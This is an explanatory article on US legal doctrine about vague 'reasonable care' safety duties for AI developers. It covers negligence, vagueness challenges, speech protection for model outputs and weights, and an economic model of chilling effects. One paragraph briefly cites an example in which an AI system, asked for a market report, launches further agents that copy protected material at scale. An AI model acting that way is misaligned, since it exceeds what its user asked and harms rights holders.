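# How vague safety duties change what AI developers build and publish

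## What is a vague safety duty, and what would it mean for one to chill research?

A safety duty is a legal obligation on AI developers to prevent or reduce harm from their systems. Some safety duties are precise, but others only require developers to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe or to guard against "foreseeable misuse". Lawyers call such wording vague, or open-textured, because a regulator, judge or jury has to decide what it required, often after something has gone wrong.

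Since 2024, legislators in the United States and Europe have argued over whether to write duties of this kind for AI. Supporters say that reasonable care is a familiar test, which a competent company already meets. Critics say that developers who cannot tell what the law forbids will avoid more than it requires, and will give up open models, research and safety reports that nobody meant to discourage. Direct evidence is scarce, because legislators in three US states wrote such a duty into a bill or a statute and then removed it before it took effect. People on both sides also use "vague" and "chilling" loosely, which makes the evidence that does exist harder to interpret.

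### Rules and standards

A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while "drive carefully" is a standard. A driver can check her speed on the dashboard, but a court decides afterwards whether she drove carefully, considering the rain, the traffic and the state of her brakes. AI law contains both kinds of duty. "Report incidents within 15 days" is a rule, and a compliance officer can put the deadline in a calendar. "Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm" is a standard, which gives her no fixed requirement to check against.

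*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the choice between the two, distinguishes them by when their content is set. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts and agencies give a standard its content afterwards. Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate matter. This separation is useful because a law as short as "No entry" can be clear, while a two-hundred-page regulation can be vague if every page requires "appropriate" measures.

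Most real duties fall between precise rules and vague standards. Even the 15-day rule is partly vague, because someone must decide what counts as an incident and when the 15 days begin. Standards also become more precise as courts apply them. Once courts have ruled on enough cases of bald tyres, for example, careful driving includes checking the tread.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this spectrum to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. They use "principle" where lawyers say "standard". They argue that rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator who does not yet know which behaviour would best serve its purpose, so they recommend starting mostly with principles and moving towards rules over time.

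The recommendation depends on regulators and outside parties closely monitoring how developers comply, and on seven stated assumptions, including that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. Critics of vague duties reject that assumption in particular, and Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects the assumptions might prefer more rules. The recommendation also covers only frontier developers, so it doesn't address university laboratories or volunteer projects that a broadly drafted law might catch. A regulator who oversees a company month by month can explain what a principle means as they go, but a jury that considers the question once, after a disaster, can't give that guidance.

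### Reasonable care, step by step

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence, the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness. An injured person who sues must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Suppose a company releases a model and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, harming patients. Patients who sued the company for negligence would have to prove all four.

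Duty is usually easy to establish in a negligence case. Zipursky (2009), in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*, finds in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, a strong default that everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others physically. A judge may narrow the duty for a whole class of cases, but only for a stated reason of principle or policy.

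Breach is the failure to take that care, and it is the source of the vagueness. The *Restatement* lists the main factors as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity and the burden of the precautions that would have reduced the risk. A jury weighs these factors unless the facts are so one-sided that reasonable people could not disagree.

To prove causation, the patients must show that the harm would not have happened without the company's carelessness, and that it came from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. Zipursky gives the standard example: a father hands his child a loaded gun, and the child drops it on somebody's foot. The father was careless because the gun might go off, but an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so he is not liable for that injury. By the same reasoning, if a developer carelessly skipped testing whether its model would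 help with weapons, that would not make it liable for a bad recipe that gave a user food poisoning.

Damage means a loss the law compensates, such as physical injury or broken property, but often not purely financial or emotional loss. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, wants courts to extend the duty to economic and emotional injury where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would.

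The best-known account of breach is Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Tugs nearby had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, the man employed to mind it, had been away for twenty-one hours, and nobody knew it was leaking. Hand wrote that no general rule settles when a bargee's absence makes the owner liable. Liability depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is at fault if B is less than P times L.

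Suppose a developer can run an extra round of tests for $2 million. The tests would reliably catch a flaw that might otherwise cause $500 million of damage. If the chance of that damage is 1%, P times L is $5 million, and skipping the tests is negligent. If the chance is 0.1%, P times L is $500,000, and skipping them is reasonable. The threshold is 0.4%, where P times L equals the cost of the tests.

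The formula is clear enough, but P is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate the chance of a common type of pump failing from records of past failures. For a new kind of model the records are thin, and two honest engineers could easily disagree about whether P is above or below 0.4%. The jury will make its own estimate later, knowing that the disaster happened.

Hand's opinion also shows how slowly a standard becomes specific. He held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, in a crowded wartime harbour, unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether anyone had to be aboard at night, so owners still had to guess about that.

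### Where foreseeability enters

Negligence law uses "foreseeable" in several ways, and Zipursky complains that the word has an "accordion-like meaning". It matters mainly to breach. The *Restatement* applies it to both P and L, so the jury should ask how likely and how severe the harm would have looked to a reasonable person beforehand. Officially, what hindsight reveals about the true odds doesn't count. Some judges also use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists at all, which the *Restatement* rejects because it takes the question away from the jury. In causation, many courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whereas the *Restatement* prefers the test in the gun example. The two tests can give different answers. A child dropping a gun on a foot is foreseeable, but it isn't the risk that makes handing a child a gun negligent.

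A developer can be liable for a risk it did not foresee if a reasonable developer would have foreseen it. The *Restatement* adds that reasonable care sometimes includes investigating how likely an injury is, which for AI means testing. In theory, then, a company cannot escape liability by choosing not to test.

Whether that holds up in practice for AI is less certain. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, argue that the autonomy of recent systems can act as a shield for the people behind them. In their example a user asks for a report on market trends, and the system launches further agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. Neither the user nor the developer chose that. If a court found it unforeseeable, the open wording would have worked in the developer's favour. Vagueness does not always cost the developer; it can also cost the victim. (The European Union's AI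 Act has its own statutory definition of foreseeable misuse, with different problems.)

### The duty that already exists

Vague safety duties don't depend on an AI statute. California's civil code already makes everyone responsible for injuries that come from a "want of ordinary care or skill", according to H2O's *Breach of Duty*, a chapter of an open legal casebook. An analysis in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, concludes that frontier developers "already have considerable liability exposure" if they negligently develop, store or release a system that causes physical harm or property damage. Liability for negligence arises only from unreasonable risk-taking, the newsletter fathomai points out.

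Defenders of vague duties rely heavily on the argument that developers already owe them. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends a 2024 California bill that combined a duty of reasonable care with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, describes reasonable care as something developers already owed. That is right about the wording, but a statute can repeat the words of an existing duty and still change a developer's legal position. A negligence suit requires an injured person. Under the California bill, the attorney general could also have sued, and a court could have ordered a developer to change course before anyone was hurt.

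The relevant comparison is therefore between a vague statute and the vague tort law that already applies. Any caution that negligence law causes would exist without the statute, so it isn't an effect of the statute.

### Three complaints that sound like one

Developers may object to a safety duty because it is unclear what would violate it, because the penalty is high, or because the required measures are costly or impossible. Only the first objection is about vagueness.

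One way to separate vagueness from other objections to a law is to ask whether the objection would remain if the law were perfectly clear. A law that requires every developer to buy a $50 million audit by 1 March is clear, but a small company would still be right to object to the cost. A law that requires developers to recall every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download is also clear, but no developer could obey it. A 15-day reporting deadline is clear and feasible, but a fine of a tenth of annual revenue for missing it is frightening. A bare duty of reasonable care with a maximum fine of $100 is very vague, but almost no company would change its plans because of it.

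The last example shows why people conflate these complaints. A high penalty makes vagueness worse, because doubt about where the line falls matters more when the punishment for crossing it is severe. But the remedies differ. Lawmakers can address an unclear line by writing definitions or a safe harbour, a provision that protects anyone who meets stated conditions. They can address a harsh penalty by capping it and an impossible measure by deleting it. The distinction also affects what evidence can prove. If a company leaves a state whose new law is unclear, punitive and expensive, its departure is very weak evidence of the effect of vagueness.

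### What "chilling" means

The standard account of chilling effects comes from Schauer (1978), *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, an article about free speech. As Penney (2022) reconstructs it in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, a law chills an activity when fear of legal punishment, uncertainty about the law and the cost of defending a case together deter people from doing something lawful. People can be uncertain about how a court will rule as well as what the law means, so even someone who is sure that her conduct is legal has to allow for a judge or jury getting it wrong. The Supreme Court had described this effect in a 1964 libel case, saying that critics of officials who are afraid of having to prove every fact "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

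Schauer distinguishes this from "benign deterrence", in which the law deters people from conduct it forbids. A safety law is supposed to deter, so if a duty of reasonable care leads a developer to drop a reckless release, the duty has worked as intended, even if the developer complains of a chill. That complaint has force only if the release was lawful and, outside the area of free speech, also worth having.

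A chill is hard to establish under a standard. Suppose the developer in the earlier example can afford neither the $2 million tests nor a lawsuit, and shelves the model. If the chance of the $500 million loss was 1%, the duty deterred the release as intended. If the chance was 0.1%, the duty chilled a lawful release. An outsider sees the same shelved model in both cases. Any claim to have observed a chill therefore depends on a judgment about how dangerous the abandoned activity was, so people who disagree about AI risk will also disagree about the chill.

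Schauer wrote about constitutionally protected activity, mainly speech. Some legal writers keep that scope. Youn (2013), for example, defines a chilling effect as indirectly deterring a speaker from exercising First Amendment rights. Courts mostly do the same. *Chill*, a law review article on the doctrine, finds that judges have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law because it might chill anything other than speech. Penney notes, though, that Schauer's reasoning also fits other lawful activity. A safety duty can chill open release in practice even if no court would act on that effect.

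Penney has a different objection to Schauer's model, which assumes that people calculate risks and then fall silent. He considers it narrow and weakly supported, and argues that chilling mostly works through conformity, with people moving towards whatever they take to be the accepted norm. Applied to AI, his theory predicts that developers unsure what reasonable care requires would copy the largest company's safety plan, whether or not it suited their own systems, rather than withdraw a model.

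### The decisions a vague duty could change

A vague duty could change what a developer builds, what it releases, what it tests and records, and what it publishes. It might increase some of these activities and reduce others. For example, a company might build the model it had planned but keep the weights private, test more, and publish less about the results.

Most of the public argument is about whether to release a model, a decision that is harder when the weights are open. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers if problems appear, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Before releasing open weights, it therefore has to judge every later use, including uses by strangers who have altered the model.

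The pressures conflict most directly in testing. Reasonable care can require a developer to look for dangers, but a written test result is also evidence that the developer knew of them. Ramakrishnan, discussing society's reliance on frontier developers to discover the risks of their own systems, calls tort liability "actively perverse" in certain respects and wants regulation before harm occurs to counter this. A statute that only restated reasonable care would not solve that problem. Publication adds further exposure, since a paper that describes a weakness makes the evidence available to every future claimant.

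Outsiders also see only some of these decisions. Reporters notice when a company cancels an announced open release, but nobody outside the company hears about a test that an engineer decided not to run, or a project that a lawyer talked a team out of in its first week.

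## Can a court strike down a safety duty for being vague?

A US court can strike down a safety duty for being vague, though courts rarely do this to laws that regulate business. The Constitution's due process clauses bar the government from punishing people under a law too unclear to follow, and lawyers call such a law void for vagueness. A developer facing a statutory duty of reasonable care could ask a federal judge to block it before it is enforced. The judge would consider both the wording and the kind of law it appears in, because courts tolerate more vagueness in some laws than in others.

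### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The usual statement of the vagueness doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). In April 1969, about 200 people demonstrated beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, after the principal failed to act on Black students' complaints. Police arrested 40 of them, including Richard Grayned. One of his two $25 fines was for breaking an ordinance against wilfully making a noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. He argued that nobody could tell how much noise the ordinance prohibited.

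Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for the Court, gave two main reasons for refusing to enforce vague laws. First, people need a reasonable opportunity to know what a law prohibits so they can obey it. Second, officials need explicit standards, because without them police, judges and juries make policy case by case and may punish people they dislike. A challenger needs to win on only one of these grounds. A court might strike down a duty to avoid "irresponsible AI", for example, solely because it let an attorney general sue only the companies that had criticised the governor. Marshall added that vague laws do more harm when they affect speech, because people who can't tell what is prohibited also avoid saying things that are lawful.

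Grayned lost his challenge to the noise ordinance, although the Court called the question close. The ordinance set no decibel limit, but it applied only beside a school during school hours, and a jury could determine whether noise had disrupted lessons. Illinois courts had also read similar wording to require an imminent disturbance. Marshall contrasted this with an ordinance the Court had struck down a year earlier, which punished groups on the pavement for behaviour "annoying" to passers-by, a standard that varied with who was passing. An imprecise word is much more likely to survive a challenge when it refers to something other people can check.

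### When courts demand more clarity

Ten years later, in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court explained which laws need the most clarity. An Illinois village had passed an ordinance requiring shops to buy a licence before selling items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold pipes and rolling papers along with records and jewellery, sued before the village had enforced it against the shop.

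Under *Hoffman Estates*, a criminal law must be clearer than a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake are worse for the defendant. Economic regulation can be less precise, since businesses plan ahead, can be expected to read the law and can often ask the regulator what it means. A requirement that the defendant acted knowingly or intentionally also helps the government defend a law, because it reduces the chance of punishing someone without warning. Perhaps the most important factor is whether the law threatens constitutional rights. If it interferes with speech, a stricter test applies.

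The village's fines were nominally civil, but its lawyer conceded that the ordinance was "quasi-criminal", so the Court applied a fairly strict test but still upheld the ordinance. Flipside sold roach clips, which the village's guidelines named, and displayed pipes next to a book called *Marijuana Grower's Guide*. The Court held that someone whose own conduct a law clearly covers can't complain that the law is unclear about other people's conduct. A facial challenge attacks a whole law, while an as-applied challenge concerns one party's situation. To win a facial challenge to a law that did not touch protected conduct, a challenger had to show that the law was vague in every application.

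Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes these factors as blunt categories, and they are crude, since a civil penalty can bankrupt a company while a criminal fine may be trivial. Still, the categories have mostly protected business regulation. McCarl (2014) found that judges routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic rules, even those with criminal penalties. A developer who challenged a civil safety duty as vague would face that record.

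### Why "reasonable" usually survives

The classic defence of flexible wording comes from antitrust law. The Sherman Act makes it a crime to restrain trade, and by 1911 the Supreme Court had read it to forbid only undue restraints. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), executives charged under the Act argued that they could not know in advance which restraints a jury would find undue. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the law often makes a man's fate depend on his "estimating rightly, that is, as the jury subsequently estimates it, some matter of degree". He gave the example of homicide, where the same fatal act may be murder, manslaughter or an accident depending on how dangerous it was in the circumstances the defendant knew about. If a judgment about danger can justify a prison sentence, it can presumably also justify fining a company for breaching a safety duty.

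During and after the First World War, Congress made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors charged a grocery company over its price for sugar, and in *United States v. Cohen Grocery Co.* (1921) the Supreme Court struck the provision down as too vague. Trial judges had tried conscientiously to apply it but had reached conflicting results, because Congress had not told them what to compare a price with. Comparing it with the grocer's costs, his rivals' prices or the prewar price of sugar could give different answers.

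In negligence cases, courts judge reasonable care by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of precautions, and they have long done so in cases about barges, cars and medicines. The sugar law had no such test or history. So a duty to take "reasonable care to prevent" a defined harm gives courts an existing body of law to apply, which a duty of "reasonable AI development" would mostly lack.

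### What *Johnson* and *Dimaya* changed

For decades governments defended vague laws by naming one case that the law plainly covered. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) made that harder. A federal statute lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving "conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Under the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine the ordinary version of the crime, and decide whether that version was risky enough. After trying several times to make this test workable, the Court held the clause void. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a vague provision is not saved just because some conduct clearly falls within it. He noted that the Court had struck down a law against unreasonable prices, even though a grocer who charged a thousand dollars for a pound of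 sugar would obviously have broken it.

*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the reasoning to deportation, a civil matter. The statute had similar wording and required the same imagined crime. Four justices applied the strict criminal standard because deportation is such a severe penalty. Justice Neil Gorsuch, the fifth vote, went further. He observed that modern civil laws often impose heavier penalties than criminal ones, and doubted that people facing them deserve less notice. A developer facing a civil penalty of many millions of dollars would quote him, but his was one vote, and the Court did not adopt a strict standard for civil laws in general.

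The best support for safety duties in Scalia's opinion is his statement that he did not doubt that laws may apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. A jury deciding whether a company tested its model carefully enough would be judging what that company did. A statute that lets an attorney general act before any harm is harder to defend this way, since a judge might have to imagine how strangers would use an unreleased model.

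### "Well-being", "best interests" and age ratings

The most useful recent tests come from laws that protect children online, because legislators have written many of them in broad terms and the technology industry has sued repeatedly. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, decided *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, a case about the state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Among other restrictions on how online businesses could use children's data, the act prohibited uses that a business knew, or had reason to know, were "materially detrimental" to a child's physical health, mental health or "well-being". It also barred certain uses unless the business could show a compelling reason that they were in "the best interests of children". Penalties ran up to $2,500 per child for negligent violations and $7,500 for intentional ones, so a negligent practice affecting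 a million children could in principle cost $2.5 billion.

California argued that the words had ordinary meanings and gave clear examples, such as using a child's data to connect her to an abuser or to recommend gambling. The Ninth Circuit replied that these were extreme cases and that the statute did not help a business decide what to do about sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. Because the statute referred to "a child", a service with millions of young users might break the law whenever one of them reacted badly.

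The state relied on the long history of "best interests" in custody disputes. But a family judge applies the phrase to one child, with evidence about her, whereas a website has to decide in advance what is good for every child who might visit. The court found that the phrase no longer had a clear meaning when applied to websites. "Reasonable care" could face the same objection. It has a settled use in lawsuits over a particular accident, but under a safety statute a developer has to apply it in advance to every possible user of a general-purpose system.

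The phrase "reason to know" did not save the provision either. Such language helps when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as whether a buyer will turn cold medicine into methamphetamine. Here, a business could know every relevant fact about its service and still not know whether distraction counted as material detriment.

This decision is awkward for anyone who assumes that courts will wave civil business regulation through. The act regulated companies, its penalties were civil and it contained a knowledge requirement of sorts. The trial judge had found that a facial free-speech challenge to these same data provisions was unlikely to succeed, and the appeals court upheld the block on vagueness alone. What sank the provisions, though, was mainly an undefined harm. The same act required businesses to estimate users' ages with "a reasonable level of certainty appropriate to the risks", and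 the trial judge had rejected the vagueness challenge to that requirement. (The appeals court sent the age provision back for more work on the speech question.)

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Marmor (2026) notes in *Ninth Circuit Issues Mixed Ruling on California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* that the rejected terms appear in other states' design codes, which may open those codes to challenge. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the act in court, counters in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina don't use those terms. It also expects that California could delete the vague words and keep most of the substance. Both can be right, because the court rejected particular phrases but not the idea of a design code.

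Texas lost more completely. In December 2025 a federal judge in Austin blocked its App Store Accountability Act, which was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. The act required developers to give every app an age rating, and app stores to check users' ages and obtain parental consent for minors. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the judge found that it restricted a vast amount of lawful speech and was too vague. The act made companies liable for knowingly misrepresenting a rating but didn't say what content suited which age group. The judge expected stores to over-censor to avoid liability. He applied the stricter test reserved for speech, so the ruling is weak evidence about a duty that concerns only physical safety or security. It does show that limiting liability to "knowing" violations does little to fix a vague law if the law doesn't define what companies must know.

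### A reasonable-care duty on an AI company

A state might require the largest AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties, and punish violations with civil fines. A defender of the law would say that its penalties are civil, that it regulates wealthy companies with legal departments, and that juries already know the reasonable-care test. Mass casualties are also a far more definite harm than damage to a child's "well-being". A company could hardly claim surprise if it had run no safety tests on a model that then helped someone build a weapon. If the state gave an agency power to issue guidance, a court could count that in the law's favour, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Hoffman Estates*.

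A challenger would say that, despite the duty's familiar words, juries would have to answer an unfamiliar question. Juries can assess careful driving because they have seen a great deal of driving and can hear from people who have driven for a living. No one has comparable experience with catastrophic misuse of an AI model, and even engineers can disagree about how likely it is. On this view, the duty resembles the sugar law, under which honest judges reached conflicting answers because they had no shared baseline.

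The challenger has found a real weakness in the duty, but probably not one that would get it struck down. Courts mostly treat a law as vague only when its requirements are unclear, not when the facts are uncertain. The executives in Holmes's case couldn't predict the jury's verdict either. The outcome would also depend on which harms the law covers. The 2024 California bill dealt mainly with mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, but it also covered other grave harms of comparable severity, and that last phrase would be harder to defend in court. A duty to protect users' "well-being" would conflict with the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. Similar disputes over data security have gone both ways: the hotel company Wyndham lost a fair-notice argument against a federal regulator, while the laboratory LabMD escaped an order that was too indefinite to enforce.

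Predictions like this rest on analogy because legislators removed the broad AI duties before anyone could be sued under them. The nearest decision on an AI statute concerns AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026 that requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI, which has also sued Colorado over its AI law, asked a federal court to block AB 2013.

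In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to strike down California's AI training disclosure law for vagueness. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes his opinion at length. He accepted that "high-level summary" was not perfectly clear by itself, but the law followed it with twelve topics, including the sources of the data, their approximate size and whether they contained personal information. When xAI objected that the law never defined "dataset", Bernal observed that the company had used the word with ease throughout its own complaint. xAI also argued that because the list was not exhaustive, it could never be sure it had disclosed enough. He answered that a law may be clear enough with no list at all, so an incomplete one was probably sufficient. He would not consider whether the law covered models licensed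 from other companies, because xAI hadn't alleged that it had any.

Judge Bernal decided only whether xAI was likely to win, and he expected later evidence to settle several points, such as whether data used in "training" differ from data used in "development". The decision gives modest support to AI laws that contain lists, and much less to a bare duty of care, which has no list like the twelve topics in this law.

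### Are model outputs and weights speech?

Challengers have the best chance of getting a stricter vagueness test when a law threatens speech, so they have a strong reason to describe AI regulation as speech regulation. They could point to what a model writes or to the release of its weights, the trained parameters that make it work.

xAI argued that AB 2013 was an indirect attempt to influence the viewpoints its models express. Bernal found nothing in the statute to support that and so did not have to decide whether those viewpoints belong to anybody. A federal judge in Florida came closer to that question in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's lawsuit over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots. The company claimed First Amendment protection, but the judge said she was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output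 was speech.

People who favour protecting AI output as speech argue that developers shape a model's answers through training, much as an editor shapes a magazine, and that readers have a right to receive information regardless of its source. Opponents reply that no person chose the particular sentence. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about social media, asking whether a company is still expressing itself once it hands decisions about content to an AI tool. The argument about readers' rights seems harder to dismiss because it does not depend on finding a human author.

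Courts have already considered whether the First Amendment protects computer code, and the same question arises for model weights. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that it protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, reasoning that the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it conveyed. Weights look more like the DVD program, since they are billions of numbers that nobody reads as prose and that people mostly download to run the model. A scientist who publishes a small model's weights with a paper so that others can check her findings has a stronger claim to be communicating than a company distributing a product.

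A developer could lose part of that argument and still benefit. Suppose a court followed *Corley* and held that releasing weights is speech, but that a state may restrict it for safety reasons. A clear restriction would probably be upheld, but a vague one would also have to pass the stricter vagueness test because it would affect protected activity.

Challenging the entire statute would still be difficult, because a duty of care also covers how a company guards its servers, tests its models and uses them internally, and little of that is expression. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit lifted the block on the act as a whole because the industry group NetChoice had not set out what activities the law regulated and how many of them were expressive. The court suggested that NetChoice could have sued on behalf of particular members instead. A narrower suit might not succeed either. In August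 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) denied preliminary injunctions to Meta, TikTok and Google, which had each sued the state's attorney general.

Legislators who try to avoid vagueness by requiring disclosure instead face a First Amendment problem, because even a clear order to publish something compels speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three levels of review that might apply. Courts are most lenient towards required disclosures of factual, uncontroversial information about a product. For other rules on commercial speech, the state must show that it demands no more than it needs. Courts are strictest when the state compels non-commercial speech, and laws rarely survive that review.

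Bernal chose the middle level for AB 2013. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning eventually, but had not shown that it was likely to. The company appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief supporting lenient review, on the ground that accurate information about AI products helps people as consumers and citizens. xAI put its case to the appeals court on 18 November 2026, and ten days later the judges had published no decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

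California and New York now require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, which contain judgments as well as facts. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risks their services posed to children, partly because it made them give opinions on a contested subject. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask for facts. Developers can easily give a factual answer about the size of a dataset, but it is much harder to give one about the chance of a catastrophe. A state that replaced an unclear duty of care with a precise duty to publish a risk assessment could make its law easier to challenge.

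### A constitutional law can still chill

Vagueness doctrine sets a minimum standard of clarity. A judge who upholds a duty has decided that people can understand it well enough to be punished under it, but they may still be too unsure of its limits to carry on with lawful work. The judge does not ask how much of that work a cautious company will abandon, or whether the public would miss it. In *Hoffman Estates*, the U.S. Supreme Court expressly declined to consider whether drug paraphernalia laws were wise or effective.

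Vagueness doctrine doesn't help a developer who never gets to court. A challenge takes money, and an as-applied claim also requires the developer to describe its plans to a judge and to the state that might sue it. For a volunteer project, dropping a release is far easier than litigating over it.

Before he sued, Flipside's owner asked which of his goods the new ordinance covered, and the village attorney advised him to clear out a section of the shop "for his protection". He removed the pipes and cigarette papers, but also key chains, necklaces, earrings and mirrors. Under the village's guidelines, the key chains, jewellery and mirrors would have needed a licence, if at all, only because of what they were displayed beside. Officials later gave confused testimony about which items the ordinance covered, but the Court upheld it without a dissent.

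## What should developers do, in theory, when the legal line is unclear?

Since the 1980s, economists have studied the kind of caution that Flipside's owner showed, and they don't think an unclear law always produces it. The same vague duty can make one company too careful and another careless, depending mostly on how unclear the line is, how much a finding of fault costs and how often anyone enforces the law.

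### Two pressures in opposite directions

The basic model comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's economics bureau. In the model, a company has to decide how careful to be before it knows where a court will draw the line.

An unclear legal standard weakens a company's incentive to be careful, because a careless company may escape blame. But it also gives the company a new reason to take extra care, which lowers both the chance of harm and the chance that a court will find fault if harm happens anyway. Society gains only from the lower chance of harm, since avoiding blame just moves the loss from the company to the victims. The company gains from both, so it will spend money on precautions to get both. Under a clear standard, it would have no reason to do more than comply.

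In the model, x is the riskiness of the company's conduct, L(x) is the expected harm and F(x) is the chance that a court will find fault with conduct that risky. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

(1 − F)L′ − F′L

F is the chance that the company is found at fault, and L is the expected harm. F′ and L′ are how much each rises when the company takes more risk. So (1 − F)L′ is the part of the extra harm that the company expects not to pay for, and F′L is the increase in its expected payments because a finding of fault is more likely. The company takes too little care if (1 − F)L′ is larger than F′L, and too much if it is smaller.

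### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model and can take no care, moderate care or heavy care in testing it. An accident would cause harm worth 100 in any unit of money. With no care, the risk of an accident is 10%. Moderate care costs 3 and cuts the risk to 4%, and heavy care costs 6 and cuts it to 3%. The table shows the total cost to society, which is the cost of care plus the expected harm, and the developer's own expected loss under three kinds of duty.

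| Care taken | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, clear duty | Developer's cost, vague duty with severe losses | Developer's cost, vague duty with weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 30 | 3 |
| Moderate | 7 | 3 | 9 | 3.8 |
| Heavy | 9 | 6 | 6.9 | 6.15 |

Moderate care is best for society. Heavy care costs 3 more and prevents only 1 more in expected harm.

Under a clear duty to take moderate care, a developer that takes none pays for every accident and expects to lose 10. A developer that takes moderate care owes nothing even if an accident happens, so it pays only the 3 for testing. The developer therefore chooses moderate care, as society would want.

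Now suppose the law requires only "reasonable care", and a developer found at fault loses 300 in damages, legal fees, penalties and lost customers. A jury would be certain to blame a developer that took no care, 50% likely to blame one that took moderate care, and 10% likely to blame one that took heavy care. Moderate care costs 3 + (4% × 50% × 300) = 9, and heavy care costs 6 + (3% × 10% × 300) = 6.9. The developer chooses heavy care, mainly to cut its chance of being blamed from 50% to 10%.

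Weak enforcement reverses the result. Suppose a finding of fault costs only 100 and victims can seldom prove their case, so the chance of liability is 30% with no care, 20% with moderate care and 5% with heavy care. The developer now does nothing, because its expected loss of 3 is less than the cost of either kind of testing.

The developer took too much care because the duty was both vague and backed by large losses. If the duty had been clear, moderate care would still have cost 3 with losses of 300, and the developer would have chosen it. If the duty had been vague but the losses only 100, the developer would also have chosen moderate care, which would have cost 5 against 6.3 for heavy care. With these chances of blame, heavy care is cheaper only when losses exceed about 176.

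### Whether to release at all

The developer can also withhold the model. Suppose that releasing it for free is worth 5 to the developer, in reputation and recruits, and 40 to everyone else. Under the clear duty, release costs the developer 3, so it goes ahead. Under the vague duty with severe losses, the cheapest way to release costs it 6.9, so it withholds the model.

Withholding the model harms society far more than testing it too much. Excessive testing costs society 2, because it raises testing and accident costs from 7 to 9. Withholding the model costs society 38, because it gives up benefits of 45 to save testing and accident costs of 7. Even the weakly enforced duty is better for society than withholding, since the developer releases the model untested and society still gains 35. But this depends on the size of the harm. If an accident did harm of 1,000, releasing the model untested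 would leave society 55 worse off than withholding it.

A clear law could also stop this release. Under strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm however careful it was, moderate care would cost the developer 7, so it would withhold the model. The developer receives only 5 of the 45 in benefits, so any law that raises the developer's costs above 5 will stop the release.

The clear duty can allow releases that should be stopped. Suppose another model is worth 5 to its maker and nothing to anyone else. The cheapest safe release costs society 7, so the model shouldn't be released. But its maker pays only 3 under the clear duty, so it releases the model anyway. The vague duty correctly stops this release. Whether the public loses when a model is withdrawn therefore depends heavily on how much of the model's value goes to people other than its maker.

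### What the example assumes

The example uses invented chances of liability, so it shows that a vague duty can have these effects, but not how often it does. It assumes that the developer knows the odds of an accident and of a verdict against it, cares only about average losses and can pay 300. It also assumes that nobody sues unless there is an accident, and that testing does not delay the release or make the model worse.

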